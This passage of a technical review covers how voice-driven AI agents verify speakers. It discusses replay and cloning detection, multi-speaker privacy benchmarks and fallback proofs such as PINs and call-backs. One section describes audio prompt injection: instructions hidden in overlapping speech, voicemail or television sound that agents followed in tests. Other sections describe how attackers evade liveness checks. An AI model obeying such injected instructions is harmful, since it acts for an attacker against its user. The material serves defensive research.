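A replayed voice reaches the agent by a longer route than a live one. It travels from the principal's mouth to the attacker's recorder, through a loudspeaker, and then across a second space to the agent's microphone. Neri and Virtanen (2025), in *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection*, model both routes. Without the noise, the microphones' own effects and the separate echo paths, their model reduces to

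$$X_{\text{live}}(f) = S(f)\,H_{\text{room}}(f), \qquad X_{\text{replay}}(f) = S(f)\,H_{\text{rec}}(f)\,L(f)\,H_{\text{room}}(f)$$

Here $S$ is the speech at frequency $f$, $H_{\text{room}}$ is the effect of the space around the agent, $H_{\text{rec}}$ is the effect of the space where the attacker made the recording, and $L$ is the effect of the loudspeaker. The detector receives only $X$, so it has to detect whether the extra factors are present without being given any of the others. This helps explain why an unfamiliar room or loudspeaker can cause errors.

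Replaying synthetic speech also makes it harder to detect. In *EchoFake*, Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) played human and synthetic speech through laptops, tablets and other devices and re-recorded it. Detectors trained on existing data averaged only 59.6% accuracy on the replayed audio. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports the same weakness and suggests that re-recording removes the subtle flaws that detectors rely on.

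Training on replays helps a great deal. In *ReplayFactor*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on EchoFake to judge separately whether speech is human or synthetic and whether it is original or replayed. The detector combines a large speech model with features that capture fine detail across the frequency range. Its EER was 0.53% under familiar conditions and 3.05% with new speakers, generators and devices, compared with 11.86% for the best of the original EchoFake detectors. Without the frequency features, it was 8.11%.

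The 3.05% error rate is an average over three kinds of attack, of which replayed human speech is probably the hardest to detect. A third of the test's 19,200 attack clips were replays of human speech. At that error rate, the detector accepts about 586 attack clips. If all of these were replays of human speech, it would miss about 9% of the replays in the test. On a separate collection of replayed speech, the detector did poorly at identifying the type of attack, with F1 scores (which combine misses and false alarms) of about 40%.

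In a study by He and colleagues, a detector of replayed voice clones had more trouble with unfamiliar devices than with unfamiliar voice generators. On the Chinese dataset they built, which has 90 pairs of playback and recording devices, the detector correctly labelled 97% of replayed clones from unfamiliar generators, 83% of those from unfamiliar devices, and 74% when both were unfamiliar. The researchers also found that loudspeakers differed most visibly above 4 kHz. A traditional phone line carries almost nothing in that range, so a telephone agent would lose some of the evidence available to a smart speaker at home.

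### Breath and magnetism at close range

Sounds such as "p" and "b" release a puff of air that makes a nearby microphone pop. VoicePop, an older liveness check, looks for these pops, which are short bursts of low-frequency energy, and passes a description of their spectrum to a classifier. Playing back a recording weakens the pops and makes them less consistent.

*Pop Goes the Verifier* rebuilt VoicePop and tested it on speech from the 2019 ASVspoof competition. Before the researchers tampered with its training, it was right 69.3% of the time, or 37.5% with equal numbers of genuine and spoofed clips. About 90% of the clips in the full evaluation set were spoofed, so a program that always answered "spoofed" would have done better. The test was somewhat unfair because VoicePop was designed to catch replays, and these clips were synthetic or converted speech. Even so, the result gives little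 reason to rely on pops to detect cloned voices, and a person speaking from across a kitchen produces no pop at the microphone.

Phones can also check for a loudspeaker. *MagLive* (2024) describes a check based on changes in the magnetic field, since most loudspeakers contain a magnet. The field weakens quickly with distance, so the phone has to be close to the loudspeaker. A company can use this check through an app that reads the phone's magnetic sensor, but not over an ordinary call.

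### Direction and distance from several microphones

A mouth and a loudspeaker send sound out in different patterns, and a device with several microphones can measure some of the difference. Neri and Virtanen (2026), in *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps*, calculate how much energy arrives from each direction:

$$M(f,t,\alpha,\beta) = \left|\mathbf{a}(f,\alpha,\beta)^{\mathsf H}\,\mathbf{X}(f,t)\right|^2$$

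The vector $\mathbf{X}$ holds the sound at every microphone at frequency $f$ and time $t$. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ holds the delays expected for sound coming from horizontal angle $\alpha$ and vertical angle $\beta$. Correcting for those delays and adding the microphone signals together gives a large value when sound came from that direction. Repeating this for 91 horizontal and 41 vertical angles produces a map, which a small neural network classifies as live or replayed.

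They compared this method with M-ALRAD, a larger network that learns for itself how to combine the microphones. The test used ReMASC, a collection of real recordings and replays of 55 people on devices with two to seven microphones. The table gives EERs when the training data included the setting and when it did not:

| Setting | M-ALRAD, known | M-ALRAD, new | Acoustic maps, known | Acoustic maps, new |
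|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 8.1% | 13.8% | 13.9% | 27.1% |
| Quiet room | 5.8% | 20.3% | 19.2% | 41.6% |
| Noisy room | 7.5% | 15.1% | 11.9% | 28.3% |
| Moving vehicle | 14.0% | 24.2% | 21.7% | 43.2% |

A manufacturer can't record replays in every customer's home, so the figures for new settings better indicate how a home speaker will perform. Training on simulated rooms hasn't yet solved this problem. When Neri and Virtanen trained versions of M-ALRAD entirely on simulated rooms, equal error rates (EERs) were between 8% and 14% in simulation but between 19% and 62% on real recordings, where most results were close to guessing.

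Extra microphones did not reliably help either. M-ALRAD did best on the two-microphone device, at 5.2%, and worst on the seven-microphone one, at 14.2%. The seven-microphone device recorded at a lower sampling rate, so it may have lost useful high frequencies. *Impact of Microphone Array Mismatches to Learning-based Replay Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a detector trained on one arrangement of microphones generalises poorly to others, so each new product may need its own training data.

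Noise can also make these checks less accurate. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) describes ArrayID, an older check for smart speakers. Its accuracy fell from 98.8% with white noise at 45 decibels to 86.3% at 65 decibels, roughly the level of conversation. The test involved ten people and one loudspeaker, so the drop is more informative than the exact figures.

### Sensors on or near the body

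A sensor touching the skin, unlike a microphone, mostly picks up its wearer. *Beyond the Voice* (2025) describes VAuth, which puts an accelerometer in earbuds, glasses or a necklace. It compares vibrations of the wearer's body with the microphone signal and carries out a command only if they match. Jawthenticate, which has one sensor behind the ear and another near the jaw, recognised users from three seconds of speech with a balanced accuracy of 97.07%. Another design in *A Survey of Earable Technology* (2025) picks up speech as vibration inside the blocked ear canal, which physically filters out other people's voices.

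*AuthGlass* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar approach on smart glasses, using recordings of 42 people speaking 15 commands at six volume levels, captured through 16 air and bone-conduction channels. The wearer's voice spreads around the frame differently from a voice or loudspeaker elsewhere, and the check used this difference to detect live speech by the wearer with more than 96% accuracy. It also works with fewer channels, including five ordinary microphones arranged like those on Ray-Ban Meta glasses. At 96% accuracy, though, a person who gives 50 commands a day could expect about two errors daily.

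Radar needs no contact with the body. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VoxAnchor*, aim millimetre-wave radar at the speaker's throat, which vibrates by less than a millimetre during speech. The vibration shifts the phase of the reflected signal:

$$\phi(t) \approx \phi_0 - \frac{2\pi}{\lambda}\,d(t)$$

Here $d(t)$ is the movement of the throat, $\lambda$ is the radar's wavelength and $\phi_0$ is a constant. A neural network compares the movement with the audio word by word, so it can detect a single replaced word in an otherwise genuine sentence. The overall equal error rate for edited, spliced, replayed and synthetic speech was 1.7%.

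That is the lowest error rate of any sensor described here, but achieving it requires hardware that few home speakers or phones have. The check also shows only that someone's throat produced the words. An attacker might speak in front of the radar while software converts their voice and feeds the result into the audio channel. Their throat movements would then match the words, although differences in pitch or timing might still reveal the conversion. In their account of injected audio, Han and colleagues assume that nobody is speaking and the radar picks up only background noise.

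### Audio that never passes through a room

When an attacker injects audio directly into a call or app, the replay equation no longer includes $L$ and $H_{\text{room}}$, so most of the checks above lose the evidence they depend on. A detector that checks only for signs of a loudspeaker may therefore rate injected audio as more likely to be live than a real person speaking in an echoing kitchen.

Playing a cloned voice through a loudspeaker removes some traces of synthesis but adds traces of playback, while injecting it keeps the traces of synthesis and adds none of playback. An attacker can choose either method, so an agent exposed to both needs to test for both kinds of trace, as the detector by He and colleagues does. An injected recording of the principal's real voice is harder to catch because it has neither kind.

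A body sensor or radar can expose injected audio, because the audio contains speech but the sensor detects no matching movement. This works only if the attacker can't also replace the sensor's data. Han and colleagues assume that the radar and its software are trustworthy, and they exclude from their analysis an attacker who substitutes a matching pair of audio and radar recordings. They also point out that a digital signature is not enough by itself, because a compromised recorder can sign forged audio. The maker of a home speaker can protect the path from microphone to agent because it controls the whole device, whereas a bank that takes calls from any phone does not control the caller's device.

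### Why a random phrase stops only recordings

The agent can catch even a flawless recording by asking the speaker to say a phrase that an attacker could not have predicted, then transcribing the reply and checking that the words match. Four words drawn at random from a list of 2,000 give 16 trillion possible phrases, so an attacker is very unlikely to have a recording of the right one. Four random digits are much weaker, because an attacker who has recorded the principal saying all ten digits can splice together any code.

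Text-to-speech cloning defeats a check that asks the speaker to repeat a phrase, because it can say any text the agent chooses. Voice conversion makes the attack easier still, because the attacker only has to repeat the phrase. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues, 2023) describes converters that process speech in pieces of 10 to 1,000 milliseconds, with a total delay of no more than a second. The paper explains that an attacker could use one to beat rtCAPTCHA, an earlier scheme that asked people to read out a random text. The designers of rtCAPTCHA had assumed that nobody could produce the right face and voice in real time.

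In a test reported in *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024), having people read ordinary sentences aloud did little to expose cloned voices. The researchers converted recordings of the readings into other people's voices. An automatic measure of speech quality separated the originals from the conversions with an AUROC (another name for AUC) of 56%, where 50% would be guessing. A random phrase is still worth requesting where replay is likely, because it takes only a few seconds and needs no hardware, but a correct reply is almost no evidence against cloning.

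### Vocal tasks that converters handle badly

Yasur and colleagues proposed asking callers for something harder than reading, such as humming a tune, laughing, or speaking while clapping. Developers train converters mainly on normal speech, so these sounds should come out distorted. The system first records the caller's name, then describes a randomly chosen task and plays a tone. The caller passes only if all four of these conditions hold:

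$$T < \phi_1, \qquad R < \phi_2, \qquad I < \phi_3, \qquad C < \phi_4$$

$T$ is the delay before the reply, with a limit of about one second. $R$ measures how unnatural the reply sounds, $I$ measures how much the voice differs from the earlier recording, and $C$ is the probability that the caller did not do the task. Each $\phi$ is a threshold. The voice comparison is meant to stop an attacker from switching off the voice converter during the task, but it doesn't work when the task is to cough, whistle or knock, because those sounds reveal little about the voice.

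Detection accuracy ranged from 91% to 100% depending on the task, compared with 71% without tasks. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the voice converters dated from 2021 or earlier. When Mittal and colleagues tried a newer converter, FreeVC, six of the nine earlier tasks were ineffective.

They then tested 20 tasks with 100 people, producing 18,600 original recordings and 1.6 million conversions. They scored the damage to each clip as

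$$M = \frac{1}{3}\left[(1-C) + W + \left(1-\frac{R}{5}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, $C$ is 1 if the speaker did the task and 0 otherwise, $W$ is the share of word information lost, and $R$ is a predicted quality rating out of 5. Some tasks separated conversions from originals far better than others:

| Task | Damage to originals | Damage to conversions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read normally | 5% | 11% | 56% |
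| Talk over instrumental music | 17% | 53% | 98% |
| Cup a hand over the mouth | 9% | 46% | 97% |
| Say foreign words | 6% | 47% | 97% |
| Whisper | 22% | 53% | 92% |
| Sing | 9% | 21% | 70% |
| Clap while speaking | 19% | 22% | 51% |

The ten best tasks averaged 88.7%. A real person's whisper scored worse than a conversion of normal speech, so each task needs its own threshold. The strongest task requires a second device to play music, so the researchers left it out of their smartphone test.

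Genuine callers sometimes fail the tasks. Human judges accepted about 86% of genuine attempts overall, but only 43% of attempts to speak while holding the nose. An agent that required callers to do the task correctly would turn away roughly one genuine caller in seven, even if the detector made no errors. Passing doubtful cases to staff may not help much. On a harder, balanced set of clips, people working alone were right 72.6% of the time, the machine alone 87.7%, and the two together 84.5%.

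No published study seems to have retested these tasks against the converters of 2025 and 2026, and there are reasons to expect worse results. *Defense Against Synthetic Speech* (2026) notes that modern conversion is designed to preserve natural rhythm and tone, which removes obvious flaws. It also describes a collection of fake speech whose makers separated the voice from the background, converted only the voice, and recombined the two. In 2023 Yasur and colleagues had called this an open problem for live conversion. The collection weakens the argument for tasks that involve music or a second voice, although it doesn't show that anyone can do this during a call. An operator that uses vocal tasks should test them regularly against current software and expect to replace them.

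Listening tasks have also become less reliable. *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven widely used audio CAPTCHAs, which ask people to make out distorted speech, and found that AI systems solved them easily. The paper proposes using speech reduced to a few pure tones, which people can understand after hearing a clean version but which is much harder for AI models. Even if that works, it could stop only fully automated callers, because a human attacker using a voice converter would hear the answer as well as anyone.

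### What a perfect liveness check would miss

Suppose a liveness check made no mistakes. It would pass every live principal and every live impostor, so

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{live principal})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{live impostor})} = 1$$

Checking that a speaker is live does not help an agent tell one live speaker from another. The Neitzels' daughter, who ordered the doll house, was a live person speaking near the microphone, so every check in this section should have passed her.

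AuthGlass relies on a separate voice match to reject a thief who puts on stolen glasses and imitates the owner, because the thief would pass the liveness check. After a rejection, the glasses fall back on another method, such as verification on the owner's phone, which also helps owners rejected by mistake. Xu and colleagues consider voice authentication best suited to light, everyday verification and suggest that high-risk operations may still need something stronger.

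Live voice conversion makes the limit more serious, because the attacker really is a person talking now. Mittal and colleagues conclude that liveness detection is ineffective in principle against voice conversion. That is fair for an ordinary phone call, where the agent receives only sound. It is too sweeping for a device with a trusted sensor, since a converted voice from a loudspeaker doesn't match the movements of a nearby throat.

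### Synthetic voices with permission to speak

Someone who has lost their speech through illness may type words for a device to say aloud, sometimes in a clone of their former voice. The more accurate a liveness check is, the more reliably it rejects this person, and one that works correctly rejects them on every call. Most other errors are spread across many customers, who can try again, but trying again doesn't help this person.

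Vocal tasks are also hard for people who speak with difficulty, because they require control of breath, pitch and articulation. The CAPTCHA study found that existing listening tests are especially hard for people with disabilities. Ordinary voice matching is a poor substitute because it has high error rates on dysarthric speech, as measured by Kamel, Dutta and colleagues.

Researchers have mostly left these users out of their tests. Gerstner (2026), in *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, for instance, treats assistive speech as an "edge case" and excludes it from an experiment on detecting synthetic voices. A second experiment in the paper is more useful to these users because it assumes the voice is synthetic and tests whether the right person is controlling it. Gerstner converted recordings of each of 46 people into a clone of their own voice and clones of everyone else's, to try to recognise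 the person behind each clone by speaking style.

An existing speaker-verification network accepted other people speaking through a clone of the enrolled person's voice, because it responded to how the clone sounded. After further training on 40 people, it gave promising results on the remaining six. Six people and one voice converter are far too few to justify using the method at a bank. It might eventually help people who use software to make their indistinct speech clearer, but not people who type, because they have no speaking style for the network to recognise.

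An AI assistant may have a customer's full permission to rearrange a delivery, even though it isn't a live person and its voice is synthetic. A fraudster's bot can sound identical, so neither a liveness check nor a voice match can tell them apart. The company needs evidence from outside the audio that the customer delegated this particular task. The assistant should also say that it is an AI and use its own voice. If it used a clone of the customer's voice, the company would have to accept the kind of speech its detectors are built to flag.

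In a telephone relay call, a person who is deaf or can't speak types a message and an operator reads it to the business, so the voice on the line is never the customer's. US Justice Department guidance on the Americans with Disabilities Act tells businesses to accept these calls and treat them like any others. A company could apply the same principle to customers who use synthetic voices by letting them register this in advance and verifying them by a registered device or another method instead of by voice.

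The exemption has to replace the liveness check with another proof that is at least as strong. Otherwise, an attacker whose voice clone fails the check could claim to have a disability or to be an authorized assistant to get around it. If the company offers the alternative to everyone who fails, customers don't have to explain a medical condition to an automated agent, and callers with bad phone lines can use it too. An attacker who lacks the required device or other proof gains nothing from the offer.

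## Telling speakers apart in a shared conversation

A voice check at the start of a session establishes only who was speaking at that moment. The phone may then change hands, a friend may join in, or someone on television may say something that sounds like a request. Mix-ups last longer when the agent has memory because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a false match can write one person's information into another's profile, where it can affect later answers. An agent that several people can talk to therefore has to identify the speaker of each turn separately, which most audio models can't yet do reliably by themselves.

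### Keeping one person's secret from another

*VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether nine speech models could keep what one user had said from another user of the same device. In each dialogue, somebody tells the model a secret, and later either the same person or somebody else asks about it. The test has three tiers. In tier 1, the first speaker forbids the model to tell anyone, so it should refuse every request. In tier 2, the speaker says something like "Let's keep this between us", so the model should answer only that person. In tier 3, the speaker gives no instruction. The model has to recognize that something like a worry about medical results is private, and again answer only the person who shared it.

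The test set has 7,107 utterances, about 33 hours of synthetic speech split between English and Chinese. Eighteen volunteers also recorded a smaller set of 586 utterances, to check that the results hold for real voices. These are the accuracies in English:

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 2, human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models | 27–73% | 48–50% | 48–52% | 49–54% (three models) |
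| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 66% | 55% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 76% | 66% | 75% |
| Kimi-Audio, fine-tuned | 88% | 84% | 78% | 88% |
| Text model with perfect speaker labels | 97% | 88% | 85% | 92% |

In tier 2, a model that ignored the voice would be right about half the time, and none of the open models did noticeably better. Kimi-Audio withheld the secret from 73% of non-owners who asked but, judging by its overall accuracy, also from a similar share of owners. MiniCPM-o 2.6, by contrast, withheld it from only 25% of non-owners.

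The models could follow a conversation between two people well enough. When a second speaker asked about a harmless fact that the first had mentioned, the nine models answered between 86% and 99% of the English questions correctly. But the open models made more errors when the speaker changed. In a test where the speaker changed in half of the dialogues, three open models made 59% to 61% of their errors in that half.

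The fine-tuned model in the table is Kimi-Audio after training on about 4,000 hours of similar dialogues. The researchers produced the training and test dialogues in the same way, which probably raised its scores, although it did just as well on the human recordings. It still revealed the secret in about 20% of the tier 2 cases where somebody else asked, which may be tolerable when the secret is a surprise party but not when it is a bank balance.

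### How much of the error comes from hearing

The text model in the table is Gemini 2.0 Flash reading a transcript with every speaker correctly tagged. Its 88% in tier 2 is best compared with the same model's 66% from audio. Perfect text and labels reduced the error rate from 34% to 12%, so roughly a third of the audio errors seem to come from reasoning about who may know what. In the other two-thirds, the model may have misheard the words, confused the speakers, or recognised the speaker and failed to use that fact.

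Judging by Wang and colleagues' own figures, voice processing seems to be the main barrier in tier 3, not common sense as they conclude. When the same model received text and labels instead of audio, its accuracy in tier 3 rose from 55% to 85%, and the drop in accuracy from tier 2 to tier 3 shrank from eleven points to three.

Better speaker verification would not remove the remaining 12%, because even with perfect speaker labels, the text model revealed the secret in about 6% of the cases where someone else asked.

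Tier 2 accuracy fell when the other person's voice resembled the owner's, from 66% to 61% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 84% to 78% for the fine-tuned model. Gemini revealed the secret to 46% of these people, up from 37%. Unrelated conversation before the question, or a persuasive excuse from the person asking, lowered accuracy by one to four points. Relatives often sound alike, so telling speakers apart may be harder in a family home than in the main test.

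All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same group, tested newer ones on the human recordings. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 77% accuracy in English and 70% in Chinese, but it revealed the English secrets to impostors about 36% of the time. Open models, including Qwen3-Omni, still scored between 49% and 52% in English. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 75% in tier 2 and 71% in tier 3 on the English recordings, so the new generation seems to have improved little, even though the later test reminded models to consider who was speaking. Neither study includes models released after Gemini 3.

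*VoxSafeBench* also helps explain the errors that don't come from reasoning. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-Omni directly whether a speaker was a child or an adult, it was right 90% of the time. Yet when a child asked a question such as how to use a power drill, it took the speaker's age into account in only 0.5% of its replies. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 40% of replies from audio alone and in 85% when the transcript stated that the speaker was a child. Although these tests concerned age rather than identity, the result suggests giving the model the speaker's name in text rather than relying on it to infer who is speaking from the audio.

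### Following one speaker and ignoring another

Bystanders pose a slightly different problem, because they may not know that an agent is listening. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SH-Bench, which tests whether a model can attend to one main speaker and disregard another person in the background. Its test set has 200 recordings, each with ten multiple-choice questions. In half of the recordings, pairs of volunteers read scripts set in places such as a coffee shop or a shared living room. The other half mix a quieter voice into speech from real meetings.

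Each model answered the questions in two modes. In general mode, it should answer questions about both people. In selective mode, the prompt describes the main speaker and tells the model to listen only to that person, so the correct response to a question about the bystander is "I don't know". The overall score, selective efficacy, is the harmonic mean of the four accuracies:

$$SE = \frac{4}{\dfrac{1}{A_{\text{gen, main}}} + \dfrac{1}{A_{\text{gen, by}}} + \dfrac{1}{A_{\text{sel, main}}} + \dfrac{1}{A_{\text{sel, by}}}}$$

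One low accuracy pulls this average down sharply, so a model can't score well by refusing everything or by answering everything.

| Model | Main speaker, selective | Bystander, general | Bystander, selective | Selective efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Omni 2 14B | 32.9% | 15.3% | 87.0% | 34.0% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 96.3% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% | 65.5% | 59.2% | 75.8% |
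| Step-Audio-2-mini, fine-tuned | 94.3% | 81.0% | 96.1% | 91.7% |

Kimi-Audio understood bystanders best of the models without special training, but was among the worst at ignoring them. Llama-Omni 2 protected bystanders mainly by answering "I don't know" to most questions, including those about the main speaker. Without the description of the main speaker, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on bystander questions in selective mode fell from 59% to 46%.

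Fine-tuning raised the share of open-ended questions about the bystander that Step-Audio-2-mini refused in selective mode from 48% to 96%. But Zhan and colleagues trained it with a single main speaker and warn that it may fail when there are several, as is normal in a family. The benchmark also measures what a model reveals, not which instructions it follows. A model could decline to repeat a bystander's words and still let them influence a tool call.

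### Detecting whether speech is addressed to the agent

Device-directed speech detection classifies each utterance as meant for the assistant or for somebody else. A detector can use the sound of the speech, its words and signals from the speech recogniser. According to *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026), an early detector that combined all three had an equal error rate (EER) of 5.2% on devices that people speak to from across a room. A later one built on a small language model had an EER of 6.5%.

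Those rates are a bigger problem when the microphone is always on. Suppose a smart speaker in a kitchen hears 500 remarks between family members and 25 requests meant for it each day. At an error rate of 5.2%, it would respond to about 24 of the requests and 26 of the remarks, so more than half of its responses would be unwanted.

The newest tests concern models that listen continuously. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Duplex-MPE*, played synthetic conversations among three or four people to eight open systems, each acting as an assistant called Aria. The best, MiniCPM-o 4.5, spoke after 95.5% of the requests that named Aria and 4.0% of those meant for other people or devices. At the other extreme, PersonaPlex stayed quiet in only 4% of the moments when it should have.

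People don't always say the assistant's name, so the researchers made a second version of each conversation in which only the context showed whom the speaker was addressing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading transcripts with correct speaker labels, responded to 95% of the requests that included the name Aria and 30% of those that didn't. Models that infer the addressee may therefore miss many unnamed requests anyway, which reduces the drawback of requiring the name before any consequential action.

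The agent should use relevant remarks that people make to one another as information, but not treat them as orders. If one person mentions that dinner has moved to eight o'clock and another then asks Aria to set a reminder, the agent should take the time from the first remark.

### Instructions inside other audio

An attacker may play instructions near the user, or place them in a voice message or video that the user later asks the agent to summarise.

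*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) studied the first case by mixing a third party's instructions into a user's speech and testing 11 audio agents with simulated tools. Gemini 3 Pro followed the inserted instructions 69% of the time on average. Attacks also worked on a commercial AI phone. Some of the instructions were hard for people to notice or understand, so an agent can't rely on its user to object.

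*VoxSafeBench* included a related test in which a harmful request played underneath an ordinary one. The eight model variants responded unsafely in 5% to 15% of cases. For most variants, more than half of these failures involved requests that the model handled safely when they were played alone, so overlapping speech can weaken a safeguard that otherwise works.

Liu and colleagues' defence separates the overlapping voices and checks whether the speech is consistent with a single speaker. It doesn't need an enrolled voiceprint. It detected attacks with up to 96% accuracy, but false alarms increased where many people were talking. It also can't protect an agent summarising a voicemail, because the whole message may come from one voice.

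The software knows that a voicemail came from a file, which is better evidence than its sound. It can mark the entire transcript as content rather than instructions before the language model reads it. Marking may not be enough, since Wang and colleagues found that models refused harmful instructions much less often when these arrived in a tool's output than when the user gave them. The software should also withhold tools for payments, messages and locks while the model processes the file. If the caller asks for a call back, the agent can tell the owner and wait for the owner to request the call.

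A television is harder to handle because its sound reaches the same microphone as the owner's voice, without a file label. The agent has to rely on detecting who is being addressed, matching the voice and looking for traces of a loudspeaker, all of which are error-prone. When the agent itself is playing the programme, its software can compare the original audio with what the microphone picks up.

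### Labelling turns and rechecking the voice

An agent should label every turn with its speaker, given how much perfect labels helped the text model. Speaker-verification software can compare each turn with the participants' voiceprints and write a name or "unknown" beside the transcript. Only that software should be able to set the label. If a caller says "this is Anna again", those words should appear in the transcript without changing the label.

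An agent has to answer "unknown" often, because a wrong speaker label can be worse than none, as Xu, Zheng and Harwath found in their test of spoken memory. But at the error rates Gautam measured on very short turns, an agent that demanded a new check after every mismatch would constantly interrupt genuine callers.

Averaging scores over several turns reduces such errors but can hide a change of speaker. Suppose the owner's turns score 0.7, a newcomer's score 0.1, and the agent requires an average of at least 0.45. If the owner has spoken ten times, an average over the whole session stays above the threshold for the newcomer's first seven turns. An average over the last three turns falls below the threshold on the newcomer's second turn, but the first still passes and may contain a payment order.

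The agent should also check the voice in the turn that contains the request, and ask for more speech or another proof of identity if that turn is too short to judge. If the voice appears to change, the agent should suspend whatever the earlier check allowed until the new speaker has been checked. It can still answer harmless questions in the meantime.

Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a revisable interpretation becomes a stored memory, a plan or an executable request. The boundary is a useful guide to when an agent has to settle who said what. A model that listens continuously may start preparing an action before a sentence is over, but this does little harm if the software can still discard the preparation when the rest of the sentence comes from another speaker.

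### Memory that records its owner

Each stored item should be tagged with the name of the person who said it, the session, the strength of the voice match and whether the words were live speech or content from a file. Wang and colleagues explain in their security survey that misattributed or malicious information can persist and affect later reasoning or other people's interactions. If a visitor says "always let the cleaner in" and the agent stores the remark without a tag, it could later treat it as a house rule. The tag lets the agent give the instruction only as much authority as the visitor had.

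Separating memories also makes an assistant more useful. *AFA* (2026) describes an agent for shared homes that identifies the speaker and retrieves only that person's memories. This raised accuracy on the paper's personalisation test from 35.7% to 61.3%. The remaining errors show that searching the right person's memories doesn't ensure a good answer.

The software should use the tags to filter records by owner before passing any to the language model. A model can't reveal a record it never received, whereas the text model in *VoxPrivacy* sometimes revealed secrets even with perfect labels. Filtering the main store may still miss copies elsewhere. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review, describes methods for tracing one user's data through shared caches and retrieval systems. Filtering by owner also fails if the system authenticates a similar-sounding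 person as the owner, and the review lists protection against this as untested in one reported case.

Wang and colleagues object to leaving this to external checks, which they argue either require every possible speaker to register or separate people's histories so strictly that a shared assistant stops being useful. The first objection is weaker now because the agent built by Zhang and colleagues creates profiles for voices it hasn't heard before, although this raises the consent problem for guests. The second is fair, because if one person sets a timer for the pasta and another sets one for the laundry, each will want to ask about both.

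Tags can allow for this by recording who may hear an item as well as who said it. By default, anyone in the household can hear timers and shopping lists, while only the speaker can hear items about their health, money and messages. An item may belong to someone other than the person it is about. If Anna tells the agent about a surprise party for David, the memory belongs to Anna, and the agent must keep it from David.

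## Confirming identity through a device, a secret or a call back

An agent that can't tell from the audio who is speaking can ask for something a voice clone doesn't supply: a secret, a response from a registered device, or an answer when it calls a number the customer gave earlier. Fraudsters can get around all of these, mostly by talking the customer into helping. The strongest option is for the customer to approve one exact payment on their phone, but this requires a screen and usually a free hand.

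### Why US federal rules exclude voice

The US standards agency NIST sets rules for proving identity to federal government systems in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4; Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines allow a biometric check only with a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone or security key. The biometric system must wrongly match no more than one impostor in 10,000 in every demographic group, and it should wrongly reject fewer than 5% of genuine attempts. Agencies that use biometrics must always offer a non-biometric alternative.

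The guidelines prohibit voice even under those conditions: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." They give no reason specific to voice, but two of their general objections to biometrics fit it well. A false match rate doesn't account for active impersonation, and biometric traits aren't secret. Hong and colleagues tested a verifier with its threshold set exactly at NIST's limit for ordinary impostors, yet it accepted 82.7% of the voice clones from one system.

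These rules apply to federal agencies, and other organisations can choose to adopt them. They don't cover physical access, such as opening a voice-operated door lock.

European payment law is more permissive. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) describes "strong customer authentication", which combines at least two of three elements: something the customer knows, something they have, and a trait such as a fingerprint. The regulation has no separate rule for voice. It requires a "very low probability" that the system will mistake somebody else for the customer. A bank would struggle to show this for a voice check that cloned voices can pass.

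### What each proof shows

| Proof | What a success shows | How a fraudster gets past it | Hands-free use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security question | The speaker knows a fact about the customer | Looks it up, guesses it or asks the customer | Easy, but people nearby can hear |
| PIN or agreed phrase | The speaker knows a chosen secret | Overhears it, records it or asks for it | Easy, but people nearby can hear |
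| One-time code | The speaker can read the customer's messages or code app | Asks the customer for it, or takes over the phone number | Possible if the phone reads it aloud |
| Caller number | The call appears to come from the customer's line | Fakes the number or borrows the phone | No effort |
| Call back | Somebody answered the customer's line | Takes over the number or diverts its calls | Easy with a headset or car kit |
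| App approval | Somebody pressed "approve" on the registered phone | Sends prompts until the customer gives in, or deceives the customer | Needs a screen and a tap |
| Passkey | Somebody unlocked a device holding the customer's key | Steals the device and its PIN, or deceives the customer | Needs a screen and usually a touch or a look |

**Security questions** are the weakest of these because many answers are in public records, on social media or in leaked databases. Some are also easy to guess. If 5% of a regional bank's customers were born in the same city, a fraudster who names that city will pass 5% of the time.

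A PIN is much harder to guess. Suppose a fraudster's clone passes the voice match 82.7% of the time and the bank allows five attempts at a random four-digit PIN. The fraudster would get past both checks about 0.04% of the time. People don't choose PINs at random, so the real figure would be higher.

That protection disappears once the fraudster learns the PIN, and speaking it aloud makes this more likely. Somebody who records a customer saying a PIN to a kitchen speaker gets both the secret and a voice sample. The European Commission regulation requires that a breach of one element not make the others unreliable, and it's hard to see how a voice match combined with a spoken PIN meets that condition. An agreed phrase has the same weakness.

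Some banks ask for two digits of a longer PIN, chosen at random for each call, so that an eavesdropper learns only part of it. But two digits are much easier to guess, with a one in 100 chance per attempt. On a phone, the customer can instead type the whole PIN on the keypad so that people in the room don't hear it, but this requires a free hand.

### Codes and phone numbers

A speaker who gives the correct code from a text message shows that they can read messages sent to that number. A fraudster can gain that ability by persuading the victim's phone company to move the number to a new SIM card (a SIM swap), or by moving the number to another phone company.

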